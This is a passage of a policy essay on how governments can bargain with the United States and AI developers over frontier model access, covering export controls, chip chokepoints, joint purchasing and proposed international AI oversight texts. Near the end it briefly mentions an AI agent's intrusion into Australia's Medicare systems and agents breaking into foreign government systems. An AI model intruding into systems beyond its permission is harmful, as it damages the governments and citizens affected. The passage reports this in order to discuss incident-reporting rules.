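Leaders and executives also discussed who would set the rules. Al Majalla distinguishes Altman's international forum for testing models from a broader idea of Washington-led coordination among democracies. Amodei and Hassabis are closer to the second, since Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and Hassabis wants an American-led watchdog. The choice matters to a country such as Kazakhstan, which might be able to join a wide forum but not a group limited to democracies.

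The two ideas soon looked alike in practice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the leaders' lunch that the forum would be for democratic countries and led by the United States. He called its standards a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Under either plan, a country would probably keep its access by following rules that Washington had the largest role in writing.

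Macron expected progress on access within weeks. In a joint statement, G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 without needing an exemption. The reported terms did not promise allies notice or an explanation if controls were imposed again.

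### When a threat is believable

A government that wants more than a favour needs something to withhold. Suppose it threatens to do so unless Washington restores access to a model, and Washington refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the country C and would have a probability p of changing Washington's mind. If access is worth V, the country gains by going ahead only when:

pV > C

If V is £2 billion and p is 20 per cent, then pV is £400 million. A measure that would cost the country £1 billion looks like a bluff, while one that would cost £100 million does not. A government might still act at a loss so that others believe it next time. But the United States will give way only if it expects the measure to hurt it more than the concession would, so the country needs to threaten something that would do little harm to itself and a lot to the United States.

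Most countries' main asset is their customers. Banning American models would hurt those customers too, so the threat of a ban is more believable when they have a good substitute. If a ministry pays £100 for a service worth £130 to it and has no substitute, giving up the service costs it £30. If it can buy a rival service worth £105 for £80, switching costs it only £5. The developer loses £100 in sales either way.

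However, the lost sales would hurt the developer, not the officials who ordered the cut-off. President Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" at the time of the June directive, so he may not have minded if it lost European business. Developers can also leave a market before it shuts them out. In 2024, Meta withheld some new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A large market has more influence when it sets conditions a company can meet at reasonable cost than when it threatens to shut the company out.

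The Netherlands and Germany control a step in the chip supply chain that no other country can replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. In July 2026 the Dutch government published an international AI strategy that aims to reduce dependence on other countries and build partnerships along the supply chain, according to NL Digital Government. Holland High Tech's *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026) lists the chip industry among Dutch strengths.

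A Dutch export ban would work far too slowly to end a cut-off like the one in June. Chipmakers would keep the machines they have, and Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung would suffer before any American AI developer. ASML, which sold about €28 billion of equipment and services in 2024, would lose much of its income. The United States could retaliate, since ASML makes the machines' light source, a vital part, in San Diego. The Netherlands has used this power mainly on Washington's behalf, by refusing since 2019 to let ASML send its most advanced machines to China.

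The chokepoint could matter more as part of an agreement. Three Berkeley academics argue in Mint that governments could halt production of chips suitable for training new frontier models while still allowing chips that only run approved ones. Anyone who cheated would have to secretly use hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years to get well beyond today's models. The academics concede that the plan needs a thorough count of existing chips and patience in Washington and Beijing. It would also need cooperation from the Dutch and German governments, which could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the approved models.

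Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. Norway has plentiful hydropower, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, covers compute, defence, AI security and international governance. A government can credibly threaten to refuse a new site, particularly where residents already oppose it, but the developer can often build elsewhere. Once a site is running, the developer has more to lose, but cutting off its power would frighten away other investors.

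The maximum effect of this threat is also fairly small. Song and colleagues estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. On those figures, even a joint shutdown by all the other countries would remove only 10/85, or about 12 per cent, of the compute outside China. A host country could get more from terms agreed before construction. For instance, it could reserve some of the chips for its own hospitals and public services in an emergency, with an open-weight model ready to run on them.

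Testing expertise is useful to AI developers, but it gives a country little leverage over them. If Britain stopped testing models, developers would lose free help in finding faults, but Britain would lose its own means of assessing the dangers. Developers can also withhold their models from the testers. Anthropic reportedly kept its latest model from AISI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The article appeared in September, when Britain and the United States were about to announce closer military cooperation on AI.

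An institute's expertise would carry more weight if other governments relied on its results. A developer can ignore a bad report from one institute, but this would be harder if 20 countries required that institute's approval before a model went on sale. Burnham has taken a step towards this by offering AISI's help to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Each country would still have to pass a law requiring the approval.

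Countries can also bargain by buying together. If ten countries each spent $300 million a year with a developer whose revenue was $60 billion, they would together account for 5 per cent of its sales, compared with 0.5 per cent each. But the developer could give the largest member a reason to leave by offering it early access to its next model, which would weaken the rest of the group's bargaining position. Members would have to agree in advance not to accept such offers.

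By buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly, EU member states avoided bidding against one another, but even a large contract did not secure timely delivery. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses that the European Commission said the company had promised. The EU then restricted exports, and Italy was able to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia because they were in Italy. A country buying access to an AI model that runs on servers in Virginia would have only its contract to rely on.

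### Managed interdependence

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country can control every layer of AI. The layers run from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications, and a few firms or countries dominate several of them. A government that tries to own everything may end up with an expensive system that few people use. It may also split the market into incompatible national products or protect weak domestic companies.

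The Brookings paper recommends managed interdependence instead. A government would first list what it depends on at each layer of the AI supply chain and fix the problems it realistically can. It would then buy from several suppliers and allied countries, and use standards and contracts to make switching easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings, and all could lose business if countries built their own systems. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and the argument about supply chains is persuasive regardless of the funding.

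The June cut-off supports the advice about switching. Other American models stayed on sale, so customers that could move their work easily had alternatives. But American suppliers share the risk of government restrictions, as OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 showed later that month. To guard against that risk, a country needs at least one supplier outside American control or a downloaded model that it can run itself.

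Alliances were less effective. Officials heard from six of America's closest partners within days, but there is no public evidence that this changed the outcome. A country can also be strong in most layers of the AI stack and still be unable to replace a model it needs. Tanner and colleagues rank the EU beside the United States and China as a broad leader, with member states strong in every layer except computing hardware, yet von der Leyen had to ask for access.

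It was also a mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and no hospital could have come to rely on it. A government would learn much more about whether its contracts and backups worked if it lost a model its tax office had used for two years.

### Control, access and coherence

Song and colleagues, in their Tony Blair Institute paper, argue that a government can't maximise control, access to frontier AI and policy coherence all at once. For example, it could favour control by running its own or open-weight models, and accept that they will be some months behind. It could favour access by buying the best American models, and accept being dependent on their suppliers. Or it could pursue both at the expense of coherence, with one ministry paying to build a national model while another signs a long contract with a foreign competitor.

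At Évian, von der Leyen asked for the best American models while the Commission was proposing laws to cut the EU's reliance on American technology. It could be sensible to secure access now and develop an alternative later. But Washington has less reason to favour a customer that plans to switch suppliers, and European start-ups will find it harder to raise money if public bodies keep buying American products.

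Suppose that a frontier model does ordinary work worth 110 units a day and a national model does work worth 100. Over a year, the national model yields 36,500 units. The frontier model yields 38,170, even if an 18-day cut-off leaves its users with nothing during that time. The cut-off would have to last about 33 days before the national model did better. An advertising agency could reasonably take that risk, but an emergency ward couldn't, because better service after the cut-off wouldn't help the patients it failed during it.

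The June episode also suggests that the trade-off is harsher than it first appears. Allies that gave up some control for frontier access lost the access too, because their arrangements provided good service in normal times but no protection against an American decision.

### What governments have asked for together

Governments produced two joint texts in the autumn of 2026, and Britain proposed a third for 2027.

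| Text | Who is involved | What companies would do | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | About 20 countries and the European Commission | Accept tests before release and independent evaluation | No penalty |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on national law |
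| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | The G20, if its members agree | Be open about risks, report incidents and let experts check their work | Not yet decided |

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland) on 21 September. It lists signatories from 20 countries, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

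The signatories ask companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU to enforce its existing laws now, with the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His criticism is fair to the Commission, which signed the call and already has powers under the AI Act, but less fair to Norway or Kenya, which are outside the EU.

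Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA had American support from the beginning, since President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, four years before it opened. But the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept its inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency built the same way could inspect Norway thoroughly but would need American consent to inspect laboratories in California.

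The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. Two days before its launch, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But the next day, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising AI concerns. The administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home and direct talks with its main rival, and neither gives smaller countries a say in the decision.

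France did sign the second text, in Paris on 9 November, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on the initial list of signatories. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods and results. This would help a country with few testers, because it could check other people's work instead of starting from scratch.

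The companies also committed to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. Read broadly, this could cover training and internal use, which most existing laws leave out. But a developer could argue that the competent authority for a model trained in California is American, and that American standards are voluntary. Canada or France would get more from the commitment by first naming its competent authority, publishing the standards and asking each company to confirm that it accepts them.

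### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree the Compact at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

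The Compact's aims do not bind anyone yet. Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). If the Compact works the same way, its effect on training will depend mostly on what the United States and China write into their own laws.

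The comparison with 2008 also has a weakness. Every large economy was losing money then, and each already had a banking regulator that could apply new rules. By contrast, two countries host nearly all the leading AI developers, and they may think they are winning.

The G20 has one advantage over the September signatories, because both host states belong to it. Its members produce 85 per cent of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). But it works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Hornung's *Burnham* (2026) reports that officials cancelled the group photograph at a G20 event in Atlanta in October because European diplomats would not stand with Russia's foreign minister. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could bring Washington and Beijing together on supervising AI, he replied that this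 "feels challenging".

Another difficulty is the wait before the leaders meet. At the pace AISI measured in its cyber tests, AI will by then be completing tasks about five times as long. They could agree earlier on a narrower measure, such as a 72-hour deadline for telling another government that an AI agent has broken into its systems. Meeting that deadline would not require Washington or Beijing to slow AI development.

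### Countries outside the room

Many countries belong to none of these groups. In July 2026 all United Nations members gathered in Geneva for their first meeting devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Such a meeting lets small states speak but has no power over developers. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Osmonbekov that G7 promises to include developing economies were unlikely to interest the United States.

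Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that AI companies and Washington are writing the rules while governments of the Global South watch. His main example is a planned industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting about it since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

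Görgen is right about who is missing, though some poorer countries have found other ways to take part. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, which asks for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. Such help may be more useful than a seat at a summit for a country with no testers of its own, because its officials could then assess a model before a hospital buys it.

The planned industry body would also help define how companies report incidents. According to Görgen, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion through a public mailbox, even though Australia is a close American ally. Brazil or Indonesia would have at least as much reason as Australia to want a say in whom a company must notify, and how soon, when one of its agents gets into a foreign government's systems.
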